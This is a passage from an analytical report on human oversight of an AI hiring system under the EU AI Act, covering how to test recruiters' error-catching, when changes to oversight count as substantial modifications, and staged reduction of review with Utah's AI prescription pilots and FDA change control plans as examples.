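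The experiments also don't show that nothing is lost, because they tested a kind of bias that is nearly invisible in single cases. Recruiters may be much better at catching obvious errors, such as a CV that the software has scrambled or an applicant it marked down for lacking a licence that she plainly holds. Even a low catch rate adds up over many decisions. At 5%, recruiters would still save 25 of the 500 wrongly marked applicants.

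But the main reply is that the objection, if true, shows that the vendor has a risk it is not controlling. Suppose the vendor assumed in its risk assessment that recruiters would catch 60% of 500 wrongful rejections, but they catch only 5%. Then 475 get through instead of the expected 200. The sensible response is to repair the check or add another safeguard, not to cut the check further. Dropping a useless step may be reasonable once the vendor has shown that a replacement works. The replacement could combine monthly totals by group with a person who has the power to suspend the ranking.

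### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is a poor guide to whether oversight works, though companies often start with it because their logs already contain it. The careful recruiters, who reinstate 300 applicants correctly and 140 wrongly, override 440 of 4,000 marked applications, or 11%. A second team that reinstates 100 correctly and 340 wrongly has the same rate but does far less good.

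A low override rate is no easier to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers kept the system's rating in 95% of cases. The officers may have examined each case and agreed, or they may have stopped examining cases. The rising approvals in *Habituation at the Gate* could have either explanation too. Changes of mind don't prove good judgement either. In the pathology experiment, experts switched to the AI's side of the diagnostic threshold 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their original assessment had been right.

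A sudden change in the override rate is more useful than its level. If overrides fall from 11% to 3% in the month after the retailer doubles the caseload, and the ranking has not changed, the retailer has good reason to investigate. It should not rely on asking the recruiters, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident after missing a hidden defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this.

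### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checking oversight against a list of features with measuring whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been adequately trained and told about automation bias. It is cheap, and an auditor can apply it to many systems, but a company can tick every box while its overseers catch no errors. An empirical test gives direct evidence, but it requires people who know how to run studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

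Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and tests, using a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. For changes to oversight, the line between the two can be more definite. A checklist is enough to establish that an update has deleted the pause button or that overrides now need consent. Changes to workload, layout, explanations or training call for a test, because they leave the feature in place and may alter only its effect, which a checklist can barely measure.

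Planting known errors is the most direct test, and airports do it during live screening. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional images of weapons or other threats into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether he noticed. This measures how well screeners notice threats and also keeps them alert. For the hiring system, the retailer would run the same test before and after a change, at the normal pace of work, and would also include plainly unsuitable applicants to count wrong overrides.

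A test with more planted errors can detect a smaller fall in the catch rate. By the usual statistical conventions, a little over 20 planted errors before the change and the same number after it are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 20%. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the retailer would need nearly 400 each time, and more if its recruiters differ a lot in skill. A small test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that a change was harmless. Few retailers could run a test large enough to detect the smaller fall, but a vendor could pool results from many customers.

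Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Giving a brilliant applicant a very low score tests whether recruiters are paying attention, but not whether they would notice a slight, steady bias against older people. To test for that bias, the vendor could prepare pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age, give the two applications in each pair to different recruiters, and compare the outcomes. This also avoids part of the problem that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the comparison can show that age made a difference without anyone having to decide which applicant deserved the job.

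Other measures can help explain a result. A working group in the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues proposes recording how the system performs with and without oversight, how long overseers take to resolve a problem, and their mental workload. Standard measures would let authorities compare systems, and the EDPS sees an urgent need for them, but companies still have to choose their own. They also have to decide when to repeat a test. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions but don't settle how often is enough. A retailer with high staff turnover could hardly test after every new hire, but it could plant a few errors each month and look more closely when overseers catch a smaller share of them.

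## When a change to oversight is a substantial modification

A vendor can measure how far a change has weakened the recruiters' check, but the measurement alone doesn't settle whether the system needs a new conformity assessment. That depends on Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which defines a substantial modification. The definition has four elements:

- There is a change to an AI system.
- It comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
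- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Human oversight (Article 14) is one of the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so a change to it can meet the definition of a substantial modification.

For example, the vendor's update that sends rejections automatically unless a recruiter objects within a day changes software that customers are already using. The vendor's assessment describes a recruiter confirming every rejection and doesn't mention sending them automatically. The vendor also concluded that the system met Article 14 partly because it expected recruiters to read every marked application and catch 60% of the wrongful rejections. If recruiters now open only 40% of the marked applications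 before the day is up, they will correct 120 of the 500 errors instead of 300. The vendor's reasons for concluding that the system complied no longer hold, so the change has affected compliance.

The update also bears on Articles 9 and 13. Under Article 9, the vendor had to judge the remaining risks acceptable, and it did so with the recruiter's check in place. Under Article 13, its instructions must describe the oversight measures, and they now describe a step that no longer exists. The vendor therefore can't avoid the definition of substantial modification just by showing that the old confirmation step exceeded the Article 14 minimum.

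Other changes to oversight fit the definition less well, and the argument can fail at any of the four elements.

### Whether a staffing change is a change to the system

The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European standard on quality management, repeats the definition. Recruiters and shift plans are not machine-based. The Act's examples of relevant changes are also technical. Recital 128, as the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces it, mentions a change of operating system or software architecture. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so if reassigning staff counted as a substantial modification, a retailer could take on the vendor's legal obligations by changing a rota.

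*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), supports the opposite view. It proposes that official guidance sort changes that may affect compliance into four layers, and it expressly puts changes to human oversight arrangements in the last one. The right-hand column below applies each layer to the hiring system.

| Layer | Examples from CERRE | Possible effect on the recruiter's check |
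|---|---|---|
| AI model | Fine-tuning on different data; a modified architecture | The ranking makes new kinds of mistake that recruiters have not learned to spot |
| System | Added tools or data sources; revised system prompts | The software starts to send rejections itself |
| Safeguards | Reconfigured filters; changed safety thresholds | Fewer unreadable CVs trigger a warning |
| Organisation and accountability | Modified human oversight arrangements; transfers of control between provider and deployer | Recruiters check only a sample; only the vendor can pause the ranking |

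The list is a proposal, and CERRE claims only that such changes may alter a system's risk profile. It doesn't explain how an organisational change can be a change to a machine-based system.

A better argument rests on Article 14(3), which lets a provider meet part of the requirement through measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out. The vendor therefore assessed its software together with those measures. If it later rewrites its instructions so that recruiters need to read only one marked application in twenty, it has changed what it assessed, even though the code is the same.

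On this view, much depends on who makes the change. A vendor that alters the oversight it specifies is arguably changing the system, but a retailer that stops applying that oversight is using an unchanged system against its instructions, which breaches Article 26. This is a little awkward, because the same loss of oversight leads to a new assessment only when the vendor causes it. The approach does limit the vendor's duty to what the vendor controls, though, and the retailer is still responsible for the breach.

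Changing a setting falls between changing the software and changing the staffing. CERRE describes a human resources department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's configuration interface. The system's risk profile may shift even though its code and training data stay the same. Switching off the confirmation step in the settings alters how the software behaves, so it is easier to call a change to the system than a new staff rota is. If the vendor assessed the system both with and without that step, it foresaw the change. If it assessed only one of the two, the design was at fault from the start, because any customer could disable the oversight.

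The definition also applies to one system at a time, which can leave gaps. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to alert ward staff when a patient gets worse. The second system sets its alert thresholds partly from the first one's estimates. If the first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, the alerts may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alert system. Ward staff could then have weaker oversight without either system having undergone a substantial modification.

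### Trials on a live system

Changes before release are ordinary development, but vendors also test new versions on systems that customers already use. The hiring vendor might send 5% of applications through a version without the confirmation step and compare the results. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to CERRE, such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor could need a new conformity assessment before starting.

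The trial is hard to defend as research, because the applicants in the 5% receive real rejections. Article 60 allows real-world tests with a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that only wants to know how many errors would get through could instead run the new version on past applications.

### Changes the vendor foresaw

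A change counts as foreseen only if the provider foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. A vendor might argue that "foreseen" is loose enough to cover automatic rejections that its product plan mentioned as a future option, but mentioning them there is not the same as assessing them. Recital 128 supports the stricter reading. For systems that go on learning after release, it exempts changes only if the provider both pre-determined and assessed them.

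CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. If the vendor tests its recruiters at three caseloads, it pays more at the start but can later move between them. Vague wording doesn't give it the same freedom, because a vendor that recorded only that "a recruiter reviews the results" will struggle to show that it had foreseen a recruiter reading one application in twenty. This partly offsets the temptation to keep the record vague.

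### What "affected" means

Most disputes are likely to be about the meaning of "affected", which the Act doesn't define. Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, so it doesn't require an actual breach. If a change counted only when the system stopped complying, the rule would make little sense, because the vendor would carry out a new assessment only when it already knew that the system would fail.

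The word could instead cover any change to something that Articles 8 to 15 regulate. Article 14 mentions interface tools, so a new font on the recruiter's screen would count. Almost every update would then be a substantial modification, and "substantial" would add nothing to the definition. CERRE warns that such a broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends that the definition generally exclude routine changes.

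A better reading, between these two, is that a change affects compliance if the vendor can no longer rely on its earlier evidence and reasoning to conclude that the system complies. A readable new font wouldn't affect compliance, because nobody would expect it to alter what recruiters notice. Introducing automatic rejections would, because the vendor's evidence concerned recruiters who confirmed every rejection. The vendor can apply this test before release, without yet knowing how well the new arrangement will work.

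Under this reading, the measured catch rate also helps determine whether a change is a substantial modification. If the vendor decided in its risk assessment that 50 more wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications would be too many, that assessment doesn't cover a change that could plausibly cause 50 more. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 59% would cause only five more, and few companies could detect it. CERRE similarly suggests supporting the legal criteria with performance thresholds where feasible. A vendor's threshold would not bind an authority, which might consider 50 far too high.

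Improvements are harder to place. In ordinary language, a stronger check affects compliance as much as a weaker one does. CERRE calls the definition "direction-neutral", though it is making a slightly different point, that a modification might even take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a notice on EU product rules in general, is narrower. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new only if three conditions hold:

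- Someone has modified its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

A change that only reduces risk would not meet the second condition. The *Blue Guide* is not binding, but recital 128 links the AI Act's concept of substantial modification to the one used in product law, so an authority would have good reason to follow the guide.

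Even so, a vendor can't assume that a change meant as an improvement is one. Adding a pause button leaves the rest of the check as it was, so the old evidence still supports the vendor's conclusion. Replacing the confirmation screen is riskier, because recruiters using the new screen might catch more scrambled CVs but miss more wrongful rejections of older applicants, and tests on the old screen can't reveal this. If the vendor tests the new screen and finds a higher catch rate for every group, with no more wrong overrides, it has a good case that it needs no new assessment, though it will already have done much of the work that one would have involved.

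Small changes can also add up, like the five updates that together cut the catch rate from 60% to about 35%. Article 3(23) requires a comparison with the initial conformity assessment, so the vendor should judge the fifth update against the original 60%, not the 39% left after the fourth. This applies even though the article refers to "a change", which suggests judging updates one at a time. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has together become substantial, and accepts that this would add to companies' work.

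CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard could lead providers to run more assessments than the Act requires. Its definition of substantial modification replaces the reference to the high-risk requirements with "applicable regulatory requirements", which covers more of the provider's duties. A standard can't widen the Act's definition, and the final text may differ from this October 2025 draft.

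### From advising to deciding

A change that doesn't affect compliance is still substantial if it modifies the system's intended purpose. Removing the recruiter's confirmation arguably does this, because the system then rejects candidates itself instead of recommending rejections. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and the recruiter's confirmation is one of those conditions if the vendor's manual describes it as one.

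The vendor could reply that the system still ranks applicants for the same jobs. Annex III covers recruitment and selection software without distinguishing between systems that advise and systems that decide. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, human involvement also doesn't change a system's purpose. According to CERRE, a move from one listed use to another can readily count as a substantial modification, but it is unclear whether expansion within a single listed use does.

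The reply is weaker than it looks, because those guidelines concern whether a system belongs in a broad legal category, while Article 3(23) concerns the purpose for which the vendor assessed this particular system. A change can depart from that purpose without taking the system out of the category. The vendor's description of the purpose should therefore matter most. Automatic rejections modify the purpose if the vendor's documents describe software that helps recruiters decide whom to reject, but this is arguable if they describe software that ranks applications.

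Whether removing the recruiter's confirmation changes the system's purpose will often make no practical difference, because the removal affects compliance anyway. It could matter if an authority held that only an increase in risk affects compliance, and the vendor proved that its replacement for the recruiter worked just as well. The change of purpose would then be the only ground for a new assessment.

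Using a system for a new purpose can also weaken human oversight, even if the oversight measures stay the same. In CERRE's main example, a retailer uses a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, but finds the case less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its job openings. That smaller change could still matter a great deal for oversight, because recruiters who know shop work would be checking the rejections of accountants and engineers.

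### What a new assessment involves

Under recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as a new AI system. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for it, even if the only user is a deployer that already had the old version. The hiring vendor would do this assessment itself, as it did the first one.

CERRE reports that, under the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, and has to update the technical documentation only where the modification has an impact. For the automatic rejections, the vendor could probably keep its records of where the training data came from, but it would have to repeat its tests of how many errors recruiters catch and revise the risk assessment and the instructions.

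The accuracy tests are a less obvious case. The ranking makes the same mistakes as before, so the vendor has no reason to measure them again. But the vendor judged a 5% rate of wrongful rejections acceptable when it expected recruiters to correct 300 of every 500, and the same rate may be unacceptable if they correct only 120.

The *Blue Guide* treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Repairing a pause button that has stopped working should count as maintenance, because it returns the system to the condition the vendor assessed.

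Carrying out a new assessment doesn't make a change lawful. If the vendor finds that the system no longer meets Article 14, it can't release the update. A change that falls outside the definition of substantial modification can also be unlawful, for example if the retailer moved all its recruiters to other work.

### Systems sold before the high-risk rules apply

A hiring system that the vendor first sold before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design undergoes "significant changes". Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so most of the arguments above also apply.

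The match can't be exact, however, because an older system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act. It therefore has no assessed purpose, and there is no assessment in which the vendor could have foreseen the change. The only test left is to compare the system before and after the change. For that, the vendor needs evidence of what the recruiter could do on the cut-off date, such as a dated manual and release notes, but the high-risk rules don't yet require it to keep any.

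Recital 177 covers changes in design or intended purpose, but Article 111(2) mentions only design. The article prevails where the two conflict, so a change of purpose alone may not be enough to meet Article 111(2). A staffing change is also harder to fit under "design" than under "a change to an AI system".

In a recital to the July 2026 amendments, the European Union says that later units remain exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says that any significant change ends the exemption. A small adjustment to the recruiter's screen is a change but not a significant one. Under the article itself, only a significant change ends the exemption, so later units should remain exempt after the adjustment.

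A significant change has greater consequences for older systems, because it ends their exemption and the vendor has no earlier assessment to reuse. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies about this if they plan to launch early to benefit from the exemption. The rule also gives vendors a reason not to improve poor oversight. If improvements counted as significant changes, a vendor that added a pause button to an exempt system in 2029 would lose the exemption for making the system safer. This is a strong reason to count a change as significant only if it increases risk, at least under Article 111(2).

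Because the exemption applies to each type and model, the vendor might build one customer a version without the confirmation step and argue that the original version remains exempt for everyone else. Neither the article nor the recital specifies when a customised version becomes a separate type.

### Similar tests in other product laws

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, has the closest parallel. According to CERRE, a change after release is substantial under that law if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the product was assessed. The Commission's draft guidance on applying this test to software updates focuses on whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, for instance by enabling new kinds of attack or making a known risk more likely.

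The same method works for oversight. The vendor would consider whether an update creates errors that recruiters cannot see, or makes known errors more likely to get past them. This is similar to checking whether the old evidence is still valid, but puts more emphasis on increased risk. CERRE cautions that only the method applies to the AI Act, because the Act's requirements go well beyond cybersecurity.

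The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, defines substantial modification in a way that CERRE considers similar to the *Blue Guide*'s test. CERRE's rule of thumb for that test is that a change is substantial if it makes the product more dangerous, makes it dangerous in a new way, or goes beyond what the manufacturer's first risk assessment covered, and the manufacturer must therefore add protective measures. This last condition could exclude some changes to oversight. If a manufacturer fills an operator's panel with extra alarms, the operator may miss the important ones, but it isn't obvious that the machine then needs a new protective device.

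For AI in machinery, this definition applies directly, because only a few articles of the AI Act have applied to machinery since the July 2026 amendments, and Articles 3(23) and 43(4) are not among them. If the maker of an AI-controlled robot arm removes the operator's stop function, machinery law will determine whether the change is substantial. The European Union wants the Commission to copy some of the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, including human oversight but not Article 43.

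The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes for medical devices. CERRE recommends this guidance as a model for guidance on Article 3(23). However, the group wrote it for a transitional rule on devices that hold certificates under older law. That rule resembles Article 111(2) more closely than Article 3(23), so the guidance may be most useful to vendors whose systems predate the high-risk rules.

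### The missing guidelines

*Article 96* requires the Commission to develop guidelines on the provisions related to substantial modification. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any, even in draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only classification. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported on the Commission's latest work in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and didn't mention any guidelines on substantial modification. The July 2026 amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws, but no deadline for those on substantial modification.

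CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify as substantial modifications, written for engineers and product teams as much as for lawyers. Such lists would be especially useful for oversight, where the doubtful cases are mostly everyday changes to screens, manuals and caseloads. For now, companies have to apply the definition themselves.

### A decision sequence

The following sequence puts the elements in a practical order.

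1. **When did the vendor first sell this type and model?** If it did so before the high-risk rules applied, consider whether the design has changed significantly. Otherwise, continue.
2. **What has changed?** If it is the software, a setting, the instructions or an oversight measure that the vendor specifies, continue. If it is only the retailer's staff, workload or management, there is probably no substantial modification, but the retailer may be in breach of Article 26.
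3. **Did the vendor foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment?** If so, and the change stays within what the vendor assessed, it is not a substantial modification.
4. **Does the change modify the assessed purpose, including the context and conditions of use?** If so, it is a substantial modification.
5. **Can the vendor still rely on its earlier evidence that the system meets Articles 8 to 15?** If not, the change is a substantial modification. If so, the vendor should record why.

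The table applies the sequence to five changes in the hiring example. It assumes that the vendor first sold the system after 2 December 2027 and planned none of the changes in advance.

| Change | Reasoning | Result | Clear or arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's update sends rejections automatically unless a recruiter objects within a day | The software changes, more errors are likely to get through, and the evidence about recruiters confirming every rejection no longer applies | Substantial modification | Clear |
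| The vendor rewrites the instructions so that recruiters read only one marked application in twenty | The code stays the same, but the specified oversight measure and the conditions of use change | Probably a substantial modification | Arguable |
| The vendor redesigns the screen so that recruiters read the application before they see the score | The software changes, and the old tests don't cover the new screen, but the risk may fall | Probably not, if tests show an improvement for every group and no more wrong overrides | Arguable |
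| The retailer doubles the number of applications each recruiter handles | Only the workload changes, though CERRE's list includes changes to oversight arrangements | Probably not | Arguable |
| The retailer gives the task to equally well-trained recruiters in another office, with the same time and authority | Neither the system nor the specified oversight changes | Not a substantial modification | Clear |

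Whether the rewritten instructions count as a substantial modification is arguable only because the definition refers to a change "to an AI system". Under them, recruiters would correct about 15 of the 500 errors instead of 300. An authority should be reluctant to exclude the change just because the code is the same, since a vendor could then remove most of the system's oversight by editing a manual.

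The doubled caseload is the most troubling of the five changes. If it makes recruiters hurry, wrongful rejections could double. The retailer clearly breaches Article 26 if the new caseload exceeds a maximum set in the vendor's instructions, but without such a maximum it may be hard to show that the retailer has broken any specific rule. Treating the new caseload as a substantial modification would close that gap, but the retailer would then have to assess, as provider, software that it didn't build and may not understand. The vendor can prevent the problem more easily by specifying a maximum caseload and having the software enforce it. The retailer could then exceed the limit only by changing the software or its settings, which is much easier to classify as a change to the system.

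## Relaxing oversight under a plan assessed in advance

A provider that expects its system to need less human review later can plan for this before release. A change that the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment is not a substantial modification, so the provider may be able to reduce the recruiter's checks in stages without a new assessment each time.

### The rules on planned changes

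Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that keep learning after release, such as a ranking that adjusts itself as retailers report which new staff stayed. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires that description to set out the planned changes in detail, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system in line with the high-risk requirements. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the provider's risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks.

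A planned reduction in human review fits this rule badly, because the vendor decides to reduce the recruiter's role and the change doesn't result from the ranking system's learning. The vendor would have to rely on Article 3(23), which excludes any change "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment from the definition of substantial modification and doesn't mention learning.

Article 3(23) seems best read as covering planned changes of every kind, including changes to oversight, though no court has confirmed this. The separate rule for learning systems in Article 43(4) still has a use on that reading. The provider of a learning system can't foresee each change, only the range within which changes will fall, and under Article 43(4) that is enough. Point 2(f) also applies beyond learning systems, so a careful vendor would describe a planned change to oversight in the same detail.

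The vendor can assess a later stage at the start, even though the evidence for it will come only from use, by making its conclusion conditional. For example, it might conclude before release that checking a 10% sample is acceptable if the ranking wrongly rejects fewer than 2% of a certain kind of applicant. The vendor then needs the later data only to check whether that condition holds. If the plan has no such condition, the vendor has announced the later stage without assessing it.

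### A plan to end all review after a year

Articles 3(23) and 43(4) determine whether the provider must repeat its conformity assessment, but they don't change the requirements the system must meet. Article 14 applies for as long as the system is in use and has no exception for planned changes. A system must therefore satisfy Article 14 at every stage of a plan, including the last.

Suppose the vendor's documentation contains a detailed plan to end all review of rejections after twelve months, and the vendor follows it. The change in month 13 was planned, so it may not be a substantial modification. But if nobody reads rejections, monitors the totals or can pause the ranking, no person can effectively oversee the system, and it breaches Article 14. The vendor's original declaration of conformity was also wrong, because it covered a stage that doesn't meet the requirements, and the plan would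 be evidence against the vendor.

A milder plan might stop having people read individual applications but keep a manager who monitors the totals and can suspend the ranking or reverse a rejection. Wojdyło's reading of Article 14 leaves some room for this where people can still undo the output. But without case-by-case review, up to 300 more wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications would get through, and the vendor considers even 50 more too many.

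A year without trouble is relevant, because Article 14(3) ties the strength of oversight to the risk. But recruiters were correcting errors throughout that year, so the absence of harm was partly their doing and does not prove them unnecessary. The vendor would need to examine the ranking's output before recruiters corrected it, rather than the rejections that were sent.

The vendor of a hiring system assesses itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve such a plan. The vendor could write itself a generous exemption, and an authority might discover it only years later.

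### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in the US state of Utah is an example of staged relaxation, though it runs under state law and the AI Act doesn't apply to it. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that its AI issues without a doctor's visit. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face, scores the acne and picks one of eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that only adults with mild to moderate acne can take part, and that the grounds for exclusion include pregnancy and a weakened immune system.

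Physicians' review shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends each prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards, in weekly rounds. HealthDay reports that from then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

After the 100th patient, the second stage opens only if the AI meets two conditions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement. The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss a single "hard stop", a case it should have passed to a physician at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must also approve each step. The office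 explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a missed benchmark stops the advance and that pilots leave supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", a standard that the plan to end review after a year would fail.

The office is also more reluctant to test uses in which a mistake could do serious or lasting damage. Acne creams pose little risk of either. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a physician who finds a mistake within the week can usually still stop the treatment. By then, a rejected applicant's job may have gone to someone else, so a retailer can't simply copy Utah's second stage.

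Utah also exempted this company, for this service, from its rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. A provider's plan under the AI Act doesn't exempt it from any rule, however good the evidence.

### What agreement with reviewers can prove

Utah's first pilot of this kind, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew objections to its use of agreement rates. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently.

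The objection is sound. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may lean towards it, as the pathologists did in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, and agreement then rises without any gain in safety. Agreement rates also need a baseline. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on early data from the Doctronic pilot, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is more informative than a percentage alone, though it would be better still if the clinicians had decided before seeing the AI's answer.

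An agreement rate also treats all disagreements alike, whether they concern the strength of a cream or a drug that could harm the patient. To address this, Utah sets a separate zero-tolerance condition for hard stops for Nolla, and reviewers in the Doctronic pilot score the risk in every case of disagreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also includes patient satisfaction and speed as benchmarks for the last phase, but neither is evidence that less review is safe.

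### How many cases are enough

Even a perfect record on a small number of cases leaves room for a rare error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 error-free cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Reviewers would need about 3,000 error-free cases to bring this upper limit down to 0.1%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If all of them were error-free, the upper limit would be 0.03%, but only for patients who resemble those in the test.

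Nolla's 95% condition sets a looser limit because it allows some disagreement. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a clean record puts an upper limit only on the rate of errors they would have caught. The limit for all errors is then 3/(0.6 × n), which is 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. A company that hasn't measured what share of errors its reviewers catch can't calculate this limit.

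For a particular kind of error, n is the number of times the AI could have made it. Suppose one patient in 20 has a condition that should trigger a hard stop. The first 100 patients would include about five such cases. Even if the AI handles all five correctly, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases. (This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) After 500 patients and 25 such cases with no errors, the limit is still 11%. A company can get better evidence sooner by testing the AI on many fictitious patients with these conditions.

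Utah had a similar problem with the Doctronic pilot, which could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. A rarely prescribed drug might therefore have left that phase based on the record of common ones. According to the Utah office, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

In the last stage, sampling makes rare errors slow to find. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a physician checks 10% of cases. The physician would need about 30 months to have a 95% chance of sampling even one error, but the pilot's first term is twelve months. Sampling works well for detecting a sudden, large deterioration, but for rare and serious errors the pilot has to depend on other channels, such as patients' messages to a physician and the duty to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

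### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices plan changes in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a device with AI uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

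The FDA expects these plans to be narrow. The law firm King & Spalding, summarising a 2024 draft for devices in general, reports that a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and that the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2024), notes that the manufacturer must set its criteria beforehand, and that the FDA recommends a table linking each change to its tests.

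The FDA's approach closely resembles Annex IV, point 2(f), and the three parts would suit a plan for human oversight well. The main difference is that the FDA can reject a weak plan before anyone uses the device, while a hiring vendor has no such reviewer. The vendor could partly make up for this by having outsiders check its plan and data, as Utah does. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a network of independent evaluators for the state's pilots, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

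### A plan for the hiring system

The vendor should begin with the rejections that carry the least risk. Suppose that 1,500 of the 4,000 marked applications lack something the job plainly requires, such as a forklift licence, and that the ranking is wrong about 15 of them, perhaps because it misread the CV. The other 2,500 involve judgement and contain the remaining 485 errors. Under the plan, a recruiter still confirms each of those 2,500 at every stage, and only the treatment of the 1,500 changes.

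| Stage | Rejections for a missing requirement | What opens the stage | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recruiter reads each application and confirms the rejection before it goes out | Release of the system | – |
| 2 | The system sends the rejection, and a recruiter reads every application within two working days while the job stays open | Two recruiters have separately read 1,500 such applications without seeing the ranking's result, and the upper limit on wrongful rejections is below 2% | Recruiters reverse fewer than 90% of the errors they find before someone else has the job |
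| 3 | A recruiter reads a random 10%, plus every rejection that an applicant challenges | Another 1,500 applications in stage 2 meet the same 2% limit, and recruiters reverse at least 90% of the errors they find in time | Recruiters find four or more errors in a sample of 150 |

In stage 3, the recruiters would read about 2,650 applications instead of 4,000. They would correct only one of the 15 errors among the simple rejections, instead of the nine they would correct by reading every application. In total, 208 wrongful rejections would go uncorrected instead of 200. Even if the ranking were wrong in 2% of the simple cases, the increase would be about 16, well below the vendor's limit.

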